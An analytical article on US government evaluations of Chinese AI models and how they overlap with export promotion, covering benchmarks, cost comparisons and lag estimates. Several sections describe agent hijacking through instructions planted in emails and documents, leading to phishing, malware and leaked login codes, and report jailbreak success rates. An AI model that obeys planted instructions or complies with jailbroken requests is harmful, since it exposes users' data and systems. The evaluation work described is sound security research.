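# When government AI safety evaluations double as export marketing

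## How testing AI for danger and selling it abroad came to share an office

Governments test advanced AI models to find out whether the models could help someone do serious harm. Several of those governments also help their own companies sell AI abroad. In the United States, the Department of Commerce does both. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, tests the models. Another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, runs the American AI Exports Program. Both agencies answer to the Secretary of Commerce, and a government test that finds an American model stronger or safer than a Chinese one is useful to anyone selling the American model. Whether this affects the measurements depends partly on how the tests work.

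### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities or its resistance to misuse. A capability test checks whether the model can do something harmful at all. For example, an evaluator might give the model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it writes code that exploits the flaw. A safeguard test assumes the model has the ability and probes the training and filters that make it refuse. The usual method is jailbreaking, which means getting round the refusals with carefully worded prompts, and the score is the share of harmful requests that get through. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, lists help with cyberattacks, leaked personal information and toxic text among the things a jailbroken model can produce.

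A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A weak model with no safeguards is fairly harmless. A very capable model that refuses every harmful request is safe as long as its refusals hold. They may not hold for long if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, because a user can retrain it to stop refusing.

Evaluators mostly measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A good part of the score comes from choices the evaluator makes. One is elicitation, the effort (tools, prompts, computing budget) the evaluator puts into bringing out the most a model can do. Suppose a model gets one try at each of ten hacking puzzles and solves two. With a command line, a better prompt and fifty tries, it might solve six. Both scores are valid, but the second is a much better guide to what a determined attacker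 could get out of the model. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator put in little effort, and outsiders can't tell which unless they know how hard the evaluator tried.

A held-out benchmark is a test that the evaluator keeps unpublished so that developers can't train models on its tasks. If a model scores 90% on a public set of chemistry questions and 60% on fresh questions of the same difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the public answers. But keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good.

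The evaluator also picks the reference model that the chart uses for comparison. A model that solves 40% of a set of tasks looks strong beside one that solves 25% and weak beside one that solves 80%.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in late 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned it into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. In autumn 2026 the administration began to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". It renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the export programme the American SI Exports Program. The older names are less confusing, because "Super Intelligence" in these titles covers ordinary commercial AI and the centre's best-known evaluations carry the name CAISI.

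NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties. The first continues the old institute's work: CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two more concern rival countries. CAISI assesses the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary SI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and it looks for security holes, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The fourth duty, representing US interests abroad, is of a different kind. Staff are to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with NIST colleagues to "ensure U.S.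 dominance of international SI standards". The other two duties are less contentious. CAISI writes security guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards, and it coordinates evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

These duties are an awkward fit for one office. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent does not depend on who built it, but an evaluator assessing the state of international competition works for one of the competitors. NIST mentions backdoors and covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The general security work and the voluntary agreements cover American models, but the list includes no instruction to search them for hidden behaviour.

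Opposing foreign regulation is advocacy and has little to do with measurement. If a foreign regulator wanted to require testing of American models before sale, CAISI could find itself arguing against the requirement while offering its own results as evidence that the models are sound. This case is hypothetical, but CAISI's mandate allows it. Scholars of regulation say a body has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and judge its safety. NIST does not ask CAISI's staff to sell American technology, but they must defend it abroad, which gives CAISI at least a partial dual mandate.

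### The American AI Exports Program

Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, gave Commerce 90 days to set up an export programme. The department launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Besides selling hardware, the president wanted to see that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", an aim quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*. International standards are therefore both a goal of the export programme and a duty of CAISI.

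Commerce took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026, under terms it published in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. It asked groups of companies to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services; data pipelines and labelling; AI models; cybersecurity; and applications for fields such as healthcare, finance or defence. An American company, the "anchor member", has to lead each consortium. Applicants had to name a target market but did not need a buyer, because the packages are to form a standing list that US officials can offer to foreign governments and firms. Commerce told applicants that their case would generally be stronger in markets where a buyer was choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern". The Berlin think tank GPPi, in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), takes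 this statutory category to mean mainly China.

The ownership rules differ by layer.

| Layer | American share | Suppliers from countries of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | 51% US content by value normally suffices | Applicant must disclose their products |
| Data, cybersecurity, applications | No minimum | No such company may supply these as a member |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% US-owned and US-controlled | No models from them, open-weight ones included |

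Companies from countries of concern also may not join a consortium, work as its subcontractor or act as its local partner. Companies from friendlier countries can take part in some cases. An open-weight model with a Canadian owner, for example, qualifies if a majority-American company deploys, secures and supports it. In exceptional cases, Commerce may also let a foreign "national champion" be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in a package for its home market. GPPi gives the example of the French developer Mistral in France. Chinese open-weight models cannot qualify either way, and GPPi points out that this excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

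That ban depends only on who developed the model, so a Chinese model would be excluded no matter how well it tested. A government evaluation is more likely to matter to the customer, who can download a Chinese model without U.S. government permission and may want to know how it compares with the American package. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek offered such a comparison.

*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (International Trade Administration, 2026) reported 78 applications. Officials presented this as better than expected, while former Commerce officials told Politico that the number was far lower than expected, according to GPPi. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counted only 19 anchor companies behind them, because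 several lead more than one.

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one such package, in which AI agents run on Salesforce's own models and other companies' models, over Salesforce's cloud, with Informatica's software handling the data. Salesforce says it already supported government work in more than 30 countries. That lends some weight to other analysts' suggestion, reported by GPPi, that AI companies' sales channels were working well enough before the programme existed. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a single foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires.

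Designated packages can get introductions to foreign governments, a place at official events, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing, but Commerce does not promise a licence, loan or sale.

The programme also required no CAISI test. The criteria in the Federal Register for the standing packages are compliance with the programme's rules, fit with the executive order, national security posture, and cybersecurity. NIST's work is relevant only to the cybersecurity criterion, which refers to its Cybersecurity Framework and a set of baseline security controls, Special Publication 800-53B. Applicants may follow "comparable frameworks" instead. Both NIST documents cover how an organisation protects its computer systems, so an applicant could satisfy them without anyone having checked whether its model can write an exploit or help make a pathogen. Proposals had to describe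 privacy and security measures but did not have to include evaluation results. Officials could consult CAISI under the national security criterion. They had no fixed scoring formula, and both CyberScoop and GPPi remark on how much discretion this left them in deciding what serves the national interest.

Even so, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, on the programme's website, describes a menu of "vetted" packages. Lutnick spoke of "trusted hardware" when the call for proposals opened, in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), and of American leadership in "trusted SI research" when he announced the winners. A foreign buyer might well assume that somebody had tested the models for danger. CAISI may have tested some of them under its voluntary agreements, but designation is not evidence that it did.

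The legal connection between testing and selling is thus weak, but the organisational one is stronger. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision on each export package and also oversees NIST. The Commerce Department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, and a new centre that the International Trade Administration, in *National SI Center* (2026), calls the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI.

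The export side can also count its successes in dollars, while a test that uncovers a dangerous capability yields no comparable figure for a secretary to put in a press release. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), credits its advocacy with more than $383 billion in deals since January 2025, over five times the $73.4 billion from the equivalent period of the Biden administration. These are the department's own figures and are not limited to AI.

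### Why combine the two jobs

In its proposal for a National AI Laboratory, which Commerce would sponsor, the Federation of American Scientists makes a serious case for keeping measurement and promotion close together. AI models behave unpredictably, and a hospital that wants a medical assistant, or a company that wants an agent to spend money on its behalf, needs some assurance about what it is buying. On the Federation's view, better measurement provides that assurance, which helps adoption at home and sales abroad, so exporters and evaluators both want tests that buyers trust. The Federation argues that better measurement also strengthens American negotiators, because without trusted methods of evaluation the United States cannot credibly lead on international standards, while its adversaries are already pushing their own.

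The other half of the argument is that testing models, drafting standards, deciding which models or chips warrant export controls and advising trade negotiators all require the same rare expertise. Nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, involve the Commerce Department, which struggles to hire for them. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

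The federation's remedy is a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organisation runs, free of civil service hiring rules. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is one example. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. CAISI would help oversee the laboratory. One institution would then develop the science of evaluation, look for security problems in foreign and domestic models, and supply expertise for export promotion, export controls and trade talks.

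The federation does want the laboratory to be independent of commercial interests, and it cites expert advice that a sponsor should set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. That would protect the methods but leave the choice of what to study with a department that also promotes sales. The federation also wants benchmarks developed partly to "ensure U.S. companies remain the trusted source for global AI solutions", even though an accurate benchmark might show that they are not.

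The shortage of experts seems the better of the two arguments, but it only supports sharing experts, who can advise a trade office without working under the same secretary. The argument from trust is more fragile, because foreign buyers have reason to believe an American test only if they think an American product could have failed it.

An evaluator can produce results that favor a seller without falsifying a score. Promotion could influence what the evaluator tests, which models it uses for comparison, how much effort it puts in and what it publishes. It might look for backdoors in Chinese models but not in American ones, choose a reference model that flatters the home side, put less work into eliciting a rival's abilities, or withhold an awkward result. Each of these choices can also have an innocent explanation, such as a short deadline, a small computing budget or a real security reason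 for not publishing, so a single evaluation rarely settles whether promotion influenced the results. A series of evaluations is better evidence, and so is the longer record of earlier regulators with dual mandates in aviation and nuclear power.

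## The 2025 US evaluation of DeepSeek: comparisons of cost and security

On 30 September 2025, three weeks before the Commerce Department launched its export programme, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had shaken financial markets that January with R1, a model that seemed to come close to the best American systems at a much lower cost. CAISI reported instead that DeepSeek was the more expensive choice, a finding that would be useful to its American competitors.

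CAISI's announcement quotes Secretary Lutnick: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tests support some of this, but how much depends on which American and Chinese models are compared.

### Seven models and nineteen benchmarks

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. Thirteen of the nineteen benchmarks measured performance. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, the public benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, and several mathematics contests. CAISI built others privately with universities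 and federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. V3.1 did better against other American models. In scores that CAISI republished that December for eight of the benchmarks, it beat gpt-oss on six and Opus 4 on three. Someone who wanted a free model to download, and did not need it for cyber work, could reasonably have chosen V3.1 on ability alone.

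### Why the cheaper token can be the dearer answer

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses, and some models write a great deal before they answer. *AOT* (2025), a study of AI planning for chemical synthesis, provides an example. DeepSeek charged $1.68 per million output tokens for both R1 and its plainer model V3. On one set of problems, R1 averaged about 12,100 output tokens and V3 about 1,200, so R1's output cost ten times as much. GPT-5's output price was six times R1's, but GPT-5 averaged under 1,900 tokens, so its output cost 1.9 cents, compared with 2.0 cents for R1.

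CAISI was therefore right to measure the cost of finishing a task. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the totals included retries and the model's use of outside tools. On this measure, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 and performed similarly across the thirteen performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

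CAISI put this finding under the heading "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", in the plural, but the announcement gives no cost figure for GPT-5, gpt-oss or Opus 4. The data support a useful but much smaller claim, that one American model did about as well as V3.1 for less money.

CryptoRank pointed out that the comparison also relied on the prices developers charged for access over the internet. DeepSeek's customers can also download the model and run it on their own machines, or rent it from another host. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that open weights tie the price of running a model to the cost of renting the chips, so no single vendor can set it. CAISI's average doesn't cover self-hosting, which isn't always cheaper, since a company that leaves its chips idle half the day may well pay more.

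A cost finding in this market may last only weeks. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the same week as the evaluation, too late for inclusion. CryptoRank, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that DeepSeek had cut its prices by more than half with its latest models, with no loss of performance. If a job cost $1.00 on V3.1 and 65 cents on GPT-5 mini, a successor to V3.1 that used the same number of tokens at half the price would cost 50 cents, making DeepSeek the cheaper choice again.

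### The 2026 comparison came out the other way

CAISI repeated the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro and published the results in May 2026, this time explaining how it chose the American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive.

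The filters in effect select DeepSeek's toughest American competitor on price among models of similar ability. If DeepSeek beats that model, it has probably beaten the others too. A loss, like V3.1's to GPT-5 mini, shows only that at least one American model is a better deal. The 2026 result therefore supports a general statement about DeepSeek's cost better than the 2025 result did, and CAISI made that statement in its heading, "DeepSeek V4 Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability."

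The second filter used price per token to decide which models to compare, even though the comparison was meant to look beyond price per token. An American model with expensive tokens and short answers might have cost less per task than either finalist, but the filter would have excluded it. The first filter is easier to defend, because a low price doesn't help if the model can't do the work.

CAISI also left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, because the test gives partial credit, which CAISI's cost method could not yet handle. It excluded ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. Neither reason looks suspicious, but with only seven benchmarks left, the other two could have changed the tally noticeably.

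CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which keeps the comparison like for like but leaves out money spent on failed attempts. Suppose one model costs 10 cents per attempt and solves 50% of its tasks, while another costs 14 cents and solves 80%. The second model looks 40% more expensive on the tasks both solve. Over 100 tasks, however, the first costs $10 for 50 solutions, or 20 cents each, and the second costs $14 for 80, or 17.5 cents each. The distortion was probably small for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar success rates, unless one of them ran much longer on the tasks it failed.

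The price lists for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini help explain why the results varied so much between benchmarks. V4 Pro charged $1.74 per million tokens of fresh input, more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's $0.75. Its output was somewhat cheaper, at $3.48 per million tokens against $4.50. For cached input, which is material the model has already read, V4 Pro charged about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 mini. At those prices, GPT-5.4 mini should be cheaper for a customer who submits a long document once and wants a short answer, while V4 Pro will tend to be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same files at every step.

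Outside evidence from 2026 is consistent with CAISI's second result. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing earth science, reports a total cost of $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a different V4 model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower and cost $966. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored clearly higher than DeepSeek's model, 81.7 to 73.5, and cost about $2,500. A seller could use that comparison to advertise DeepSeek's model on cost or OpenAI's on score.

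### Hijacked agents and jailbroken models

The security findings of 2025 were more lopsided than the cost findings. Many of the security findings concern agents, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack that plants malicious instructions in material an agent will read. To test for it, evaluators give the agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, hide a malicious instruction in the data, and count how often the agent follows it. AgentDojo, a public framework for such tests, simulates a workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank.

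R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The underlying rates were not tiny. In one test that Ticong describes, R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

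"Frontier" in the hijacking result meant GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed models. For anyone who wants open weights, gpt-oss is the more informative comparison. It resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so it is hard to attribute DeepSeek's weakness to its open weights.

The security comparison also depends on which safeguards were switched on. Trained refusals come with a model wherever it runs, but filters are part of the service that hosts it. Someone who pays for a hosted American model therefore gets both, while someone who downloads a model gets only the refusals.

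CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer, is explicit about this. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding any filters, to match what a self-hosting customer would have. It tested the American models over the internet with their providers' filters on, because the public gets them that way. (For the capability tests it used versions of the American models with those filters off, so that refusals wouldn't drag down the scores.)

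This is the right comparison for a company deciding between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and subscribing to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The company would use each product in roughly the form CAISI tested, so it does not need to know how Opus would behave without its filters, which only Anthropic can remove.

This is the wrong comparison for a customer who would use Z.ai's own hosted service or a third party's, since those hosts may run filters too. CAISI warns that results on hosted services could differ, especially on security and safeguards. It is also the wrong comparison for a bank with a competent security team that would put its own filter in front of any model it installed. And it can't show which developer trained the better refusals, because one side's score includes the effect of filters.

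Although the set-up makes Chinese models look worse than they might to the bank, it understates the risk of deliberate misuse, which would concern a government biosecurity official. CAISI left the trained refusals in place, though a determined user would remove them. As CAISI notes, its figures are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model.

### GLM-5.2 did better

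By July 2026 the security gap of the previous autumn had narrowed, at least for one developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none of them ever hijacked it. The tests covered four malicious goals and three routes (emails, calendar events and documents). CAISI used a separate set of trials to pick the most effective attack for each model and combination of goal and route, as a real attacker might.

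Public attacks are easier to resist because developers can train models against them. CAISI also used an automated system that keeps searching for new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The test covered only one malicious goal and one attack route, with five runs, so the ranking is tentative, and CAISI qualified it with "probably" and "potentially".

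Results on misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop exploits step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The biology test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counted against a model as much as a detailed correct one.

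CAISI (2026) described the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2 as "mixed", which seems fair. The result also limits what one can conclude from the earlier evaluation. The 2025 figures described three models from one company, and a buyer who applied them to Chinese AI in general would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 within ten months.

### Counting political narratives

CAISI also tested whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It built this test itself because no standard one exists. Evaluators ask a model politically sensitive questions and check its answers against a list of party talking points. CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking defines the score as the average percentage of those points that the model aligns with.

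In 2025 DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American ones. The difference is less striking in absolute terms. Ticong reports that V3.1 echoed such claims in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% of those in English, while the American models did so in only 2 to 3%. Since CAISI ran the weights itself, the bias must come from the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website.

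Scores vary widely by language. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones. A Gulf ministry that works in Arabic would learn little from a headline figure based on Chinese.

The method's main weakness is that it looks for only one government's propaganda. Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI never tested American models for American bias, and he is right. A model with a low score doesn't repeat Beijing's line, but it may still repeat Washington's. An American agency can reasonably care more about Chinese propaganda, but a foreign buyer would want to know about both. CAISI's 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no propaganda results.

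### Objections, and CAISI's reasons

Hartford builds uncensored AI models and openly favours open source, so he has a stake in the argument. He calls the evaluation a "political hit piece" and says it is industrial policy. CAISI says it chose a Chinese developer because the AI Action Plan directs it to study and publish evaluations of China's frontier models. CAISI thus concedes that the choice of subject was political, but that doesn't mean politics influenced the scores, and Hartford offers no evidence that any score is wrong.

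He also complains that outsiders can't reproduce results on CAISI's private benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but the V4 Pro evaluation shows why CAISI accepts it. CAISI found that the model did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report than on CAISI's own, some of which are non-public. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Both precautions are sensible, though outsiders have to take CAISI's word for the first.

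Hartford's best point is that DeepSeek's app sends data to China, while the downloaded model by itself sends nothing anywhere. He says CAISI blurred the two by counting downloads while warning about national security, and he stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware. But he goes too far in treating a local model as harmless. An agent on a company's own server still reads email from strangers, and if one of those emails hijacks it, the agent can send out the company's passwords using the tools it was given.

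Two of his criticisms are mistaken. He writes that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. It left out Llama and Mistral but did include gpt-oss. He also describes the cost finding as a claim about price per token, but it was about the cost of completed work.

### The Secretary's statement beside the data

| Lutnick's claim | Support in CAISI's results |
|---|---|
| "American AI dominates" | Partial. The best American model led on almost every performance benchmark, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight. |
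| DeepSeek is "trailing far behind" | Good for cyber, software engineering and security. Weak for general knowledge, where V3.1 was about one point behind the leader on one test. |
| Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | Little. The results justify caution about three DeepSeek models. CAISI tested no other foreign developer. |
| Commerce will "ensure continued U.S. leadership" | None. This is a promise about policy. |

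The third claim, that relying on foreign AI is shortsighted, is also strange for an exporter to make. American AI is foreign to a hospital in Brazil, so by that reasoning the hospital shouldn't buy the American package either. Lutnick presumably meant Chinese AI. He was closer to the evidence in a separate post on X, quoted by Tom's Hardware, where he wrote that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering" and warned about adversaries' control of AI.

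Others stretched the results further. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed the dangers of "PRC models" in general, which he likened to "Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Tom's Hardware applied the 35% saving to American models as a group. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if one model costs 35% less than another, the other costs about 54% more.

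A disclaimer in the full report contradicts much of this. In a passage MeriTalk quotes, CAISI wrote that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". The Secretary therefore announced American dominance on the basis of a report in which CAISI declined to call any model superior. CAISI's own announcement went further than the report, but not as far as the Secretary. In it, CAISI generalised from a single model in the heading on cost and wrote in the opening sentence that DeepSeek lagged in adoption. Yet Ticong reports that V3.1 drew about 25% more queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, than the American open-weight baseline did in its first month.

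The 2026 web pages on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no statement from the Secretary. One reports that a Chinese model cost less than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks, and the other reports that a Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI published both findings even though they could help sell Chinese models. This is fairly good evidence that the sales language of September 2025 was added to the measurements and did not determine them.

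## How the US measures China's lag: the choice of benchmarks

CAISI led its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the finding that the model's capabilities trail the frontier "by about 8 months". The figure is easy to repeat and useful to anyone selling American models, since few buyers want an outdated one. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported it as China losing ground, but the data don't support that. The gap has grown only if it used to be smaller, and CAISI wrote that the American lead "tends" to be about eight months.

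In DeepSeek's own tests, however, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, so both figures can be right. Three benchmarks account for most of the disagreement.

### From test scores to months

Benchmark percentages don't convert directly into months of lag. Going from 40% to 50% on a hard test isn't equivalent to going from 85% to 95% on an easy one, and 2024 models lack scores on some 2026 tests. CAISI handles both problems with a technique based on item response theory, a method for scoring exams. The technique treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question.

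Every model gets one number for ability, θ (theta), and every task gets one number for difficulty, δ (delta). The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability equals the difficulty, it has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

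CAISI estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit a grid of results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Models that solve tasks most others fail get high ability estimates, and tasks that few models solve get high difficulty estimates. The method can work when some results are missing, much as a teacher can compare two classes that took different exams if some pupils took both.

The fit also needs weights, because otherwise a domain with many tasks would dominate the result. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain.

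CAISI reports the resulting abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, V4 Pro's odds are about 0.28 to 1, so it solves the task 22% of the time.

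The difference is usually smaller on a whole benchmark, because benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose both models always solve half the tasks, and GPT-5.5 solves 60% of the rest. With odds 14 times worse, V4 Pro solves about 10% of the rest, and the final scores are 80% and about 55%.

CAISI converts a gap in points into months by finding when American models had the same ability. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also plots each country's leading models by release date and fits a straight line through each group. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

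This kind of lag is a poor measure of how far apart the models are today. V4 Pro would have been eight months behind GPT-5 even if no American company had released anything since. The American frontier advanced unevenly, rising about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and another 261 in the next two months or so, from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. A Chinese model that matched Opus 4.6 in April would have been only about two months behind, but 261 points below GPT-5.5.

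CAISI attaches a margin of ±28 points to V4 Pro's score, which is less than a month at the slower of those two rates. But the margin covers only the uncertainty in fitting the results CAISI had. A different but equally reasonable set of tests could have moved the score by much more.

### Where V4 Pro lost its points

CAISI published V4 Pro's scores on nine benchmarks. The weights below follow from its rule of equal domains and equal benchmarks within each.

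| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sciences | 10% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
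| FrontierScience | Sciences | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro averages 35 points on the first three benchmarks and 4 points on the other six. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from an Arizona State University platform. In each, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover hidden text. In PortBench, the model ports command-line tools, and CAISI checks each ported tool against hidden test cases. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

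These three benchmarks carry half the weight, because CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain. The three mathematics tests, on which the models nearly tie, together carry one fifth. GPT-5.5's average lead across the table is 20 points under CAISI's weighting, and almost 18 of them come from the first three rows. The lead would have been 14 points if all nine benchmarks had counted equally. CAISI uses a simple version of item response theory in which a model's ability rating depends on its weighted total over the tasks it attempted, so the weights affect the rating too.

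The actual calculation was somewhat less lopsided, because the trend chart used 16 benchmarks, including older ones. CAISI didn't list all 16 in May, but its July report on GLM-5.2 lists two older cyber tests and one older software test. If the May chart also used those, CTF-Archive made up a third of the cyber domain and PortBench a third of the software domain. The combined share of the three benchmarks then falls from half to about a third, which is still large for three tests out of 16.

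The cyber score is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive challenges and used the statistical model to estimate the 32%.

Comparing V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows that the headline depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the six benchmarks with small gaps and leads by less than a point on average across all six. On the other three it trails by 14 to 17 points. An evaluator who used only the first six would have put V4 Pro roughly level with a model two months old, as DeepSeek did.

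### Memorised answers and easy tests

The usual argument for CAISI's choice of benchmarks is that models can memorise the answers to public ones. V4 Pro's software results fit this explanation. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from 12 popular open-source projects, and by 34 points on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. CAISI describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as "held-out and uncontaminated", though it notes that a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

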